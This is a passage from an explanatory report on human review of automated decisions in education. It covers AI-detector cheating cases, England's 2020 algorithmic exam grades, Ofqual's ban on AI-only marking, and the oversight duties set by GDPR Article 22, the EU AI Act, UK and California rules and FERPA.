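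The two other results were not strong evidence of innocence, because free detectors vary greatly in quality. But they were the same kind of evidence that Adelphi was using against Newby, and a reviewer who dismissed them needed a reason to trust Turnitin more. Oelze also reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, while Newby said in his petition that he had denied using it to write the essay. Both accounts could be true if he had used it only for corrections, but a detector's score could not show whether he had.

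### Who has to prove what

Adelphi's conduct code requires a preponderance of the relevant information to find misconduct, meaning that guilt must be more likely than not. Dartmouth's medical school policies did not promise students that they would be presumed innocent or that a guilty finding would require clear and convincing evidence, according to FIRE's *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation*.

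A detector's score alone can appear to meet Adelphi's standard. In Turnitin's own test, its detector caught 84% of AI-written documents. At that rate, and with a 0.7% false-alarm rate, about 93% of flags are correct if AI wrote one essay in ten, but only about 55% are correct if it wrote one in a hundred. A committee does not know which rate of AI use is closer to the one in its own courses, and neither percentage accounts for permitted editing or anything particular to the accused student.

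In practice, a detector score often shifts the burden of proof to the student. ACU students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which the university says it no longer does. Drafts can help an innocent student, but missing drafts are poor evidence of guilt, because someone who wrote an essay in one evening and saved over the same file may have none.

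Accused students have even less to work with than the reviewer. At Melbourne, they can't see the Turnitin score or the highlighted report. The university attributes this to "system constraints". It also warns in its *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* that uploading work to a free detector could lead to a misconduct investigation, so students who follow this advice can't easily get a second opinion. At Dartmouth, students had less than 48 hours to respond to a spreadsheet that they would have needed an expert to interpret.

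It is reasonable to expect an institution that brings the charge and controls the data to produce evidence that both sides can examine. For a log, that means the complete record and somebody who can explain it. For an essay, it might mean invented references or a conversation in which the student explains the argument, although a conversation tests understanding better than authorship. A flag can still be a reason to look for such evidence. Under this rule, some students who cheat will escape punishment, particularly those who disguise AI text well. That is a real drawback in a medical school, where Compton said he did not want people to qualify for a licence without proper training.

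Institutions can reduce this problem by changing the assessment. After dropping the charges, Geisel planned in-person exams for the following year and agreed to consider open-book exams in some courses, where looking at Canvas would not be cheating. The University of Sydney allows AI in certain assessments. Danny Liu, a professor there who helped develop the policy, told the ABC, "We want to verify whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating."

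## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In 2020, England's exam regulator calculated students' grades using a public method and information that came partly from teachers, but teachers could not change a grade they thought was wrong. The students accused of cheating at Dartmouth and Melbourne faced a different problem because they could not properly examine the evidence against them.

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs and A levels because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and many university places depend on A-level grades. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had advised that socially distanced exams were the best option. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told it to find another way of awarding grades and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years.

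### From a rank to a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the procedure. In each subject, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam and ranked the pupils without ties. Schools sent these grades and rankings to the exam boards, which applied a statistical model that Ofqual had specified.

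Except in small groups, the model ignored the teachers' grades. It predicted what share of a school's pupils would get each grade in a subject:

predicted share = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's previous pupils who got that grade, usually over three years for A levels. The model also used pupils' earlier results, from GCSEs for A levels and from tests at the end of primary school for GCSEs. The term q is the share of the school's 2020 pupils who would get the grade if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results. The term p is the same calculation for the school's previous pupils, and r is the share of pupils whose earlier results were available.

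Suppose that 10% of a school's previous pupils got an A, 40% a B and 50% a C. This year it has 20 pupils with GCSE results about as good as in earlier years, so q equals p. The model allots two As, eight Bs and ten Cs, and pupils get them in the order their teacher ranked them.

| Rank | Teacher's grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–5 | A | B |
| 6–10 | B | B |
| 11–15 | B | C |
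| 16–20 | C | C |

Eight of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. If she had given all 20 an A, the calculated grades would have been the same. She could have got the third pupil an A only by ranking him above one of the first two, who would then have got a B.

Now suppose this year's pupils have better GCSEs. Nationally, 20% of pupils like them get an A, compared with 15% of pupils like the school's previous ones. If all the records are available, the predicted share of As rises from 10% to 15%, so three pupils get an A. The share stays below 20% because the school's previous pupils got fewer As than similar pupils elsewhere, and the model applies the same gap to this year's pupils.

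That assumption may be reasonable for a group, but it can be badly wrong for a pupil who is much better than anyone the school has entered before. OCR, an exam board, reportedly told the government that the model was producing rogue results, for example when able pupils followed a weak year group. Ofqual reportedly replied that appeals would correct these results.

### Why Ofqual did not use teachers' grades

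Ofqual's first reason was that teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual, using them would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a "good day".

Even a scrupulous teacher could produce generous grades by following the instructions. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. The most likely grade for each pupil is a B, so she awards ten Bs, although about three of the pupils would have got a C in the exam and she can't know which.

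Ofqual's main reason for not relying on teachers' grades alone was fairness between schools. If two equally able groups of 20 pupils get five As at one school and two at another, three pupils at the first school benefit from more generous teachers. In a normal year, exam boards check teachers' coursework marks against a common standard, but in 2020 there was no time to train teachers to apply one. Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of pupils more than their grades because research shows that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

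Ofqual's later evaluation, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, provides some evidence that grades rose unevenly across schools. Average grades rose most at schools with lower past results, probably because their grades had more room to rise. This doesn't show which schools were too generous, since some may have been improving.

It is less clear whether the model was accurate enough to replace teachers' grades. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 data, predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this about as consistent as ordinary marking, but a student whose grade is one too low can lose a university place. The test also used rankings from the 2019 exam results, because teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so it couldn't measure how often a teacher would put two pupils in the wrong order. In the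 example above, the order of the tenth and eleventh pupils decides which of them gets a B.

### Small groups and private schools

Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups. It measured a group's size by combining the 2020 entry with those of previous years. In groups of up to five, students received their teachers' grades. Between five and 15, the result depended on both the teachers' grades and the model, and above 15 the model alone set the spread of grades. Ofqual estimated from 2019 data that 3% of A-level entries were in groups of up to five and 18.5% in groups of up to 15. For GCSEs, the share in groups of up to 15 was about 1% to 5%.

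Teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small groups benefited, as Ofqual had expected. In a simulation where teachers graded 30% of pupils one grade too high, the rule raised the share of A* grades by only 0.6 percentage points across all A levels, but by 5.9 points in German, 7.8 in Latin and 12.8 in Classical Greek.

Ofqual could have kept the national totals unchanged by lowering grades in larger groups. It decided against this because it would have penalised pupils in those groups for other teachers' generosity. But those pupils were still at a disadvantage when they competed with pupils from small groups for university places.

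Pannone Corporate's *A for algorithm or U for unfair?* points out that many private schools had small groups. The share of grades at A or above rose more at private schools than at other schools. Pupils at large state schools and sixth-form colleges were more likely to have grades set by the model.

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Its school-level tests covered gender, ethnicity, special educational needs, first language and deprivation, but not whether a school charged fees. The tests also measured how accurate the model's predictions were, but pupils in small groups gained because the model determined their grades only partly or not at all.

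### Lowered grades and limited appeals

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than the teacher's grade. About 36% were one grade lower and 3% were two grades lower. Ofqual correctly emphasised that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. The national results were slightly better than in 2019, with the share of grades at A or above up by 2.4 percentage points, so the national figures did not show how many students had been downgraded.

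Only schools could appeal, and they had to argue that the exam board had applied the model incorrectly. The third pupil in the example had no case under this rule, because the board had made no mistake. Students could sit exams in the autumn, but the results would come too late for a university course starting that term.

The day before the results, the education secretary announced that students could also appeal using their result in a mock exam, a practice exam marked by their school. Ofqual published eight conditions for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them hours later. An appeal panel could have examined mock results as well as the statistics, although schools set and mark mocks in different ways.

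### The protests and the return to teachers' grades

Students and teachers protested, and several students and campaign groups began legal action. Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment on 11 August, a week after publishing its results. In England, the education secretary promised "no U-turn, no change" on 15 August, but on 17 August he and Ofqual agreed to use the teachers' grades.

Students kept their calculated grade if it was higher than their teacher's grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results came out on 20 August. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned five days later. In September, Ofqual's chair said in a written statement to a parliamentary committee that Ofqual was sorry for the "distress and anxiety" it had caused (Ofqual, 2020).

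The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to an estimated 37.7%, the largest increase in at least 20 years. About 15,000 students who had missed the grade requirements of their first-choice university now met them. Several popular courses were already full, and Durham University offered money and a choice of accommodation to students willing to start a year later.

The reversal helped students the model had marked down but brought back the unfairness the model was meant to prevent. A student whose teacher had graded cautiously now competed with students whose teachers had been generous, and nobody corrected for the difference.

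### Ofqual's claim that people were involved

The day before results were published, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) maintained that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, "either wholly, or in combination with the statistics". For a pupil in a large group, the teacher contributed the ranking.

The extent of human involvement mattered legally because data protection law restricts important decisions that are "solely automated". In a privacy statement, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that the process had "automated elements" but denied that it was solely automated. It gave two reasons. Teachers had decided the grades and rankings they submitted, and the model never changed the order of the pupils. Exam board officers would review the results before signing them off, and could investigate anomalies or reject an award.

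Ofqual seems to have gone further with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In a statement that Computer Weekly quoted, the ICO said Ofqual's position was that "automated decision-making does not take place when the standardisation model is applied", because teachers and exam board officers were involved. The ICO did not say whether it agreed. It noted that the law requires organisations to handle personal data fairly even when a decision isn't automated, and advised people with concerns to contact the exam boards first.

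In *A-levels and data protection* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020), a data protection specialist called the ICO's statement "rather odd" because it appeared to conflict with Ofqual's own description of automated elements. A process can have automated elements without being solely automated, so Ofqual's privacy statement is at least consistent, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that no automated decision-making took place at all. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons found it unclear why Ofqual took that view but thought the level of human intervention could settle the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* suggested that pupils might be able to ask Ofqual for new decisions if the original ones were solely automated.

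The rankings are the strongest support for Ofqual's argument, because they came from teachers who knew the pupils, and they determined who got the school's two As. But the teachers provided them before the model had produced any grades. Teachers in Wisconsin who took the register also supplied information for a dropout score, and that did not make them reviewers of the score. Ranking pupils takes far more judgment than taking a register, but neither task let teachers respond to the result.

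The exam board officers saw the results, but Ofqual described their task as checking that the model was working as intended in each subject and, where appropriate, at individual schools. They had no exam scripts to show whether the third pupil deserved an A, and nothing in the description suggests that they could give him one because his teacher thought he deserved it. They had some power over an award as a whole, which is different from the power to correct one student's grade. The government abandoned the calculated grades before a court had ruled on whether this review was enough.

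### A readable method without authority to change its results

The teacher in the example could have repeated the calculation and seen why her third pupil got a B. She might also have known relevant facts that the model left out, for example that he had joined from another school and was much stronger than her school's previous pupils. She understood the problem but could not act on it, which in the terms that Sterz and colleagues use means she had epistemic access but lacked causal power. A better explanation of the model would therefore not have helped her.

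Similarly, the pupil could learn that his school's past results had limited the number of As, but he had no right to argue that this was an unfair reason to give him a B. Being able to inspect a method therefore does not guarantee that the people it affects will have useful grounds for appeal.

Publishing the formula was more useful to critics of the whole system, who could point to the rule for small groups and explain why private schools had gained from it. This scrutiny came late because Ofqual released the full details only on A-level results day, although it had earlier consulted on its general approach and published a factsheet and a video. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help with the model but withdrew after seeing the confidentiality agreement its experts would have had to sign.

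Some information about individuals and results was less open than the method. Schools did not have to tell students their rank or the grade their teacher had given them until after the results were released, according to Tes' *Teachers won’t have to reveal GCSE grade info, says ICO* (2020). Ofqual refused to disclose statistics about the A-level adjustments, and the ICO later ordered it to release them.

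The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* expresses concern that the backlash will make public bodies less willing to use models in decisions. That would be unfortunate, because the model addressed a real problem with teachers' grades. A school could have used the calculated grade as a starting point, which an independent examiner could change after reading the pupil's earlier work. But doing this for hundreds of thousands of grades in one summer might have been impossible, and examiners would have needed a common standard for work that differed from school to school.

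### Ofqual's present rules on AI marking

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its policy paper (Ofqual, 2024) explains that its rules require a human judgment in marking decisions and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews the marking. The ban also applies when a school or college marks assessments for an exam board.

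Ofqual took a similar position in December 2023, when it told exam boards that using AI alone for remote invigilation was unlikely to comply with its rules.

These rules would probably not have prevented the 2020 grades. Ofqual described the 2020 model as a mathematical procedure that used no AI. In its 2024 paper, Ofqual distinguishes AI, which is "adaptive" and "autonomous", from the statistical modelling that exam boards use to support human decisions. The model also had no exam answers to mark, so a rule about who marks exams would not have given teachers power over the grades it calculated.

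Ofqual confirmed the ban in *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) and judged AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". One of its concerns is that a student who challenges an AI mark may get an unreliable explanation or none. Ofqual sees more promise in using AI to train new markers and to check human marking, which the University of Cambridge also suggests. The Texas system, in which software alone scores nearly three-quarters of answers, would presumably break Ofqual's rules.

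Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 but said "our regulatory approach remains the same" in its notice of the update, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Ofqual's chief regulator acknowledged that AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but argued that people "must remain in charge".

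It is still unclear how much a person must do to satisfy the rules. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, extends the ban to AI as the "primary" marker, so a quick human check of an AI mark would probably not be enough. Williamson also considers how people might be involved if the rules changed, whether by re-marking every answer, re-marking only some, or just monitoring the overall statistics. She leaves the necessary type and degree of human involvement as a "key regulatory question".

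## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Ofqual has not settled how much a person must do before an AI mark counts as human marking. The same question has arisen since 2018 about automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and courts and regulators have answered parts of it.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave university admission as an example of a decision with such an effect. A decision to have a counsellor make a friendly call to a student would not have such an effect, but a decision to keep the student out of a course might.

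An institution can make solely automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A state school will usually need a law, because it has no contract with Ana and she can't easily refuse what her school asks. Where a university relies on a contract or consent, a student has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own side and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, adds that such decisions should not concern children. The authorities treat this as strong advice, not an absolute ban.

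The guidelines also require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the review is a "token gesture" and the decision still counts as solely automated. A head teacher who signs 150 remedial placements in five minutes would fail this test. Ana's counsellor would probably pass it if she read the attendance record, remembered the broken leg and could take Ana off the list.

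But if the counsellor's review is meaningful, Article 22 no longer applies, so Ana cannot use it to demand human intervention or contest the decision. She can still ask to see her data and have errors corrected. A student can therefore have fewer rights when a review barely meets that standard than when there is no review.

### When the score itself is the decision

In many systems, one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in case C-634/21 in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision.

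The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank would not usually know. The court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

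Suppose Ana lives in an EU country where the education ministry calculates dropout scores and sends them to schools, much as Wisconsin did. Her school moves flagged pupils into a separate remedial programme. If staff move 146 of the 150 pupils on the list, the school is drawing strongly on the scores, and the ministry may already have made an automated decision about each pupil. The ministry could not defend itself by pointing to the counsellor, because she did not help produce the score. It would need a law that authorises such decisions.

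If the counsellor instead keeps 50 pupils out of the programme after talking to them, the ministry's position is stronger. The court did not set a percentage at which strong reliance begins, and schools have no formula for working it out. If the school only uses the scores to decide whom to ring first, the ruling probably does not apply, because a phone call has no significant effect.

The ruling concerned credit and contracts, but extending it to schools is a reasonable inference because Article 22 is not limited to contracts and the gap that worried the court is at least as wide in education. Wisconsin's counsellors could not explain a score to a parent because the state's fact sheet left out several of the inputs.

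A reviewer is also more likely to rely strongly on an opaque score, because without outside information they have little reason to depart from it. Giving reviewers that information would protect the pupil and put the ministry in a safer legal position.

### What an explanation must contain

People subject to decisions covered by Article 22 are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice explained what this means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, indicated that the customer could not afford it.

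The court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the outcome would have changed if the data had been different.

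That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Sam that average attendance would have kept him off the list. But some explanation methods may have difficulty meeting the requirement to describe what the agency "actually applied". LIME's simple formula may match the model poorly, in which case a university that relied on it would be describing a procedure it had not used. The court did not consider specific methods.

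Vendors cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrecy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. This could matter for commercial products such as Navigate, whose models students could not see. The main limitation for students is that the right to an explanation is certain only where the decision was solely automated. If a person reviewed the score properly, the university can argue that it owes a much less detailed explanation.

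### The AI Act's four educational uses

Under the GDPR, meaningful human review can take a decision outside Article 22. The EU's 2024 AI Act instead classes certain systems as "high-risk" because of their purpose and requires human oversight of them.

Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding on access or admission to an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
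- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each and of systems that fall outside them.

| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks for exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
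| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Watches students for cheating during an online exam | High-risk |
| Checks homework for plagiarism after students submit it | Not high-risk |
| Tracks engagement and gives teachers insights | Not high-risk |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Within a listed use, but exempt |

The draft says that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. A company that sells placement software can't avoid the rules by writing in its manual that a teacher must approve every recommendation. The draft notes that teachers make the final decision on placement and may override the software, but it still classifies placement tools as high-risk because they could misclassify students. The Commission evidently does not consider having a reviewer sufficient protection.

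AI detectors seem to fall outside these rules when universities use them on essays written at home, because the draft limits the cheating category to supervised tests and excludes checks on work that students have already submitted. The consequences can be just as severe as in a supervised test, as the students at Australian Catholic University found. Exam-monitoring software would be high-risk even though a teacher can check its flags by watching a recording.

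Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a human reviews the system's output.

### Whether dropout prediction is high-risk

The four uses do not include predicting dropout. A score that only tells a counsellor which students to phone does not decide admission or detect cheating. It also does not evaluate learning outcomes as the draft defines them, because the draft covers only assessments that count towards a grade, qualification or other final decision. The European Commission excludes learning analytics platforms that help teachers follow students' progress, since these "generally" do not make final decisions about a student's path. On this reading, an early warning system that leads only to phone calls and offers of tutoring is not high-risk.

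The answer changes if the system is meant to sort students. The draft treats assigning students to courses or programmes within a school as a form of admission, so software that places flagged pupils in a remedial programme would probably be high-risk. So would software that uses predicted graduation to choose university applicants or to recommend moving a pupil to a lower-level course.

A provider whose system falls within one of the four uses can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) of the Act. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work. A risk score fits none of these well. According to the draft, scoring or ranking data is more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific evaluation of a case is more than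 preparation.

The exemption is unavailable to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or performance. Estimating from Ana's attendance and marks whether she will drop out is profiling by almost any reading. But profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system also has a listed use. A dropout score is therefore fully covered if it has a listed use, but not covered at all if it only leads to advice.

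The draft is not entirely consistent about this. It exempts a tool that analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to confirm or dispel an invigilator's suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that it improves work the invigilator has already done. But the tool evaluates one student's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling. The invigilator also reads its report before deciding what to do, so it could easily influence the outcome.

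Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, but schools may use it for something else, as Racine's middle schools did with Wisconsin's dropout scores. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. A school in Racine's position could therefore become responsible for documenting and testing a model it had not built.

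The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 for consultation. The final version will not bind the courts, and a court could decide that forecasting dropout counts as assessing the level of education a pupil will reach. If the final version and the courts follow the draft, the Act will require trained oversight of software that marks exams but not of software that forecasts dropout, although a forecast is much harder to check. The Commission's approach makes more sense if the aim is to regulate the most harmful consequences, because a student can lose a university place over a wrong mark, while an unnecessary phone call prompted by a wrong forecast does little harm.

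### What reviewers, schools and students would get

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must enable the reviewer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Here is how those five things might look if Ana's school used its scores for placement.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | Example at Ana's school |
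|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that 60% of flags are false alarms, and notice if the list suddenly doubles |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a flag can make a pupil's record look worse than it is |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 0.37 means about 37 in 100 similar pupils drop out |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Take Ana off the remedial list |
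| Interrupt the system | Stop it from enrolling any more pupils |

These requirements overlap considerably with the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But Article 14 mainly requires that oversight be possible. It does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias may also still be affected by it. The Greek teachers who left half of a harsh error in place had everything they needed to correct it.

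Article 26 requires the school, as the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" presumably includes time, so a school that gives a counsellor 150 placements to review in one afternoon would have trouble showing it had complied. The school must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. If the school controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help staff make them.

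A student who believes that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the school for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The school must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, provided the decision was based on the system's output. It would therefore fill a gap in the GDPR, because Article 22 does not apply when a person meaningfully reviews the decision. Article 86 does not entitle the student to a new decision or a second reviewer.

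If a dropout system falls outside the four uses, none of these duties applies. The school then has only a general duty to promote AI literacy among its staff, and lawmakers weakened that duty in 2026. Schools must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. For the systems listed in Annex III, including those in education, Articles 6, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change what Articles 14, 26 and 86 require.

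The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has no practical effect for students yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The European Union's reasons were that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no official standard for what adequate human oversight involves.

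Many existing systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. If a system was already on the market before December 2027, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, probably including those for most state schools, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private college has no such deadline, and could buy a new copy of an old product in 2029 without the duties applying, as long as the design had not changed. Wisconsin retrained its models every year, and the regulation does not specify whether such retraining would count as a significant change of design.

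### A reviewer who cannot interpret the data

Suppose a system is high-risk and the counsellor knows what a score of 0.37 means, but not what the school's records mean. She sees "15 absences" and cannot tell whether they were due to illness, suspension or a late bus. Can the provider and the school still satisfy Article 14?

On a narrow reading, a provider can comply with Article 14 without showing the reviewer the input records. The article requires that she be able to interpret the output, but it doesn't mention the records. If the provider gave her the false-alarm rate, an explanation of the score and a button to override it, she would have all five required abilities, at least formally. The provider could also argue that the law requires only what is proportionate.

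A broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the article, which is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights. The reviewer must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. If a school changes its attendance software and late arrivals start to count as absences, hundreds of scores will rise even though attendance hasn't changed. A reviewer who doesn't know what the software counts as an absence will notice that the list is longer but won't recognize the error. She won't know which scores to override, even though she has the right to override any of them.

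The school and the provider can fix much of this without requiring the reviewer to understand the algorithm. The provider can define each input in its instructions, the school can show her the original register beside the total, and someone who understands the codes can train her. Article 26 supports this reading, since it requires competence as well as authority.

They would not be enough for inputs that nobody can interpret for a particular student, such as the trend in average mouse clicks that Tang and Bosch's participants saw. Talking to the student, which a school might argue makes up for this, would help the student but would not enable the reviewer to tell whether the system was working. In some cases, developers could replace such inputs with familiar ones and lose little accuracy. Where they can't, the more convincing conclusion is that the system does not meet Article 14, whoever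 the school appoints to oversee it. No court has ruled on the point, and the standards that are still missing may eventually settle it in the providers' favour.

### The United Kingdom, California and US federal law

Other jurisdictions define the reviewer's role differently, and some barely regulate it.

| Law | What it asks of a reviewer | Educational decisions covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
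| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, after considering all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) | Any with a significant effect | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Any with a significant effect | February 2026 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion, at larger for-profit businesses | January 2027 |
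| US federal student-privacy law | Nothing | None specifically | No date |

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in a 2025 Act. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Because the test concerns involvement in the decision itself, it would be harder to rely, as Ofqual did in 2020, on information that teachers supplied before the model ran. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can do so in regulations.

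Under the same Act, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to justify most automated decisions. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. A British version of Wisconsin's model, which used race and disability, would therefore face more restrictions than a model that used only attendance and marks.

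California's rules define human involvement most precisely. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A counsellor who approves scores she can't interpret would not count, so the institution would be treated as having no reviewer. The definition doesn't mention the data behind the output, but a reviewer would find it hard to analyse "other relevant information" without understanding the student's records.

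If nobody meets the definition, the business must notify students before using the software, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, allow them to opt out. One exception is for businesses that let students appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules' main weakness is that they leave out state schools, public universities and non-profit colleges, because they come from California's consumer privacy law, which applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size. They also leave out flags that lead only to tutoring, which is not among the listed decisions.

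The main federal student-privacy law in the United States is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). It gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to see education records and ask for corrections. It restricts whom a school can share records with, though schools can often pass them to software vendors without consent. It does not require schools to have a person review automated decisions or to explain those decisions.

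FERPA would help Ana's parents with part of her problem. They could ask to see her attendance record, and probably a stored risk score, and the school would have to respond within 45 days. If the register wrongly showed 15 absences, they could ask the school to correct it, and could request a hearing if it refused. But the Department of Education has long held that parents can't use this procedure to challenge grades or other judgments that a school has recorded accurately. A school could therefore correct the register and leave the score alone. Ana's parents could not sue under FERPA to change that, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot enforce the law in court.

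Students in the United States sometimes have other protections, including civil rights law, state law and due process at public institutions. Orion Newby, for example, won his case against Adelphi without relying on a law about AI.

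## Oversight by institutions instead of individual reviewers

Most of these laws depend on a reviewer who is competent, informed and free to disagree with the software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that even such reviewers tend to oversee software badly. He would require institutions to show that their software and their reviewers are effective before using either.

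### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". None is specifically about schools, though Green counts teachers among the officials whose judgment is at stake. His argument has four steps:

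1. Governments accept algorithms they would otherwise distrust because a person makes or reviews the final decision.
2. That is a good reason only if reviewers can catch the algorithms' mistakes.
3. Most research suggests that they can't.
4. Requiring a reviewer therefore lets faulty algorithms into use, and leaves the reviewer to take the blame for the harm.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about research. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without real review, so the claim should be tested against the stricter policies. None of these policies defines "meaningful" oversight, but together they require that reviewers be free to override the output, understand the algorithm, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

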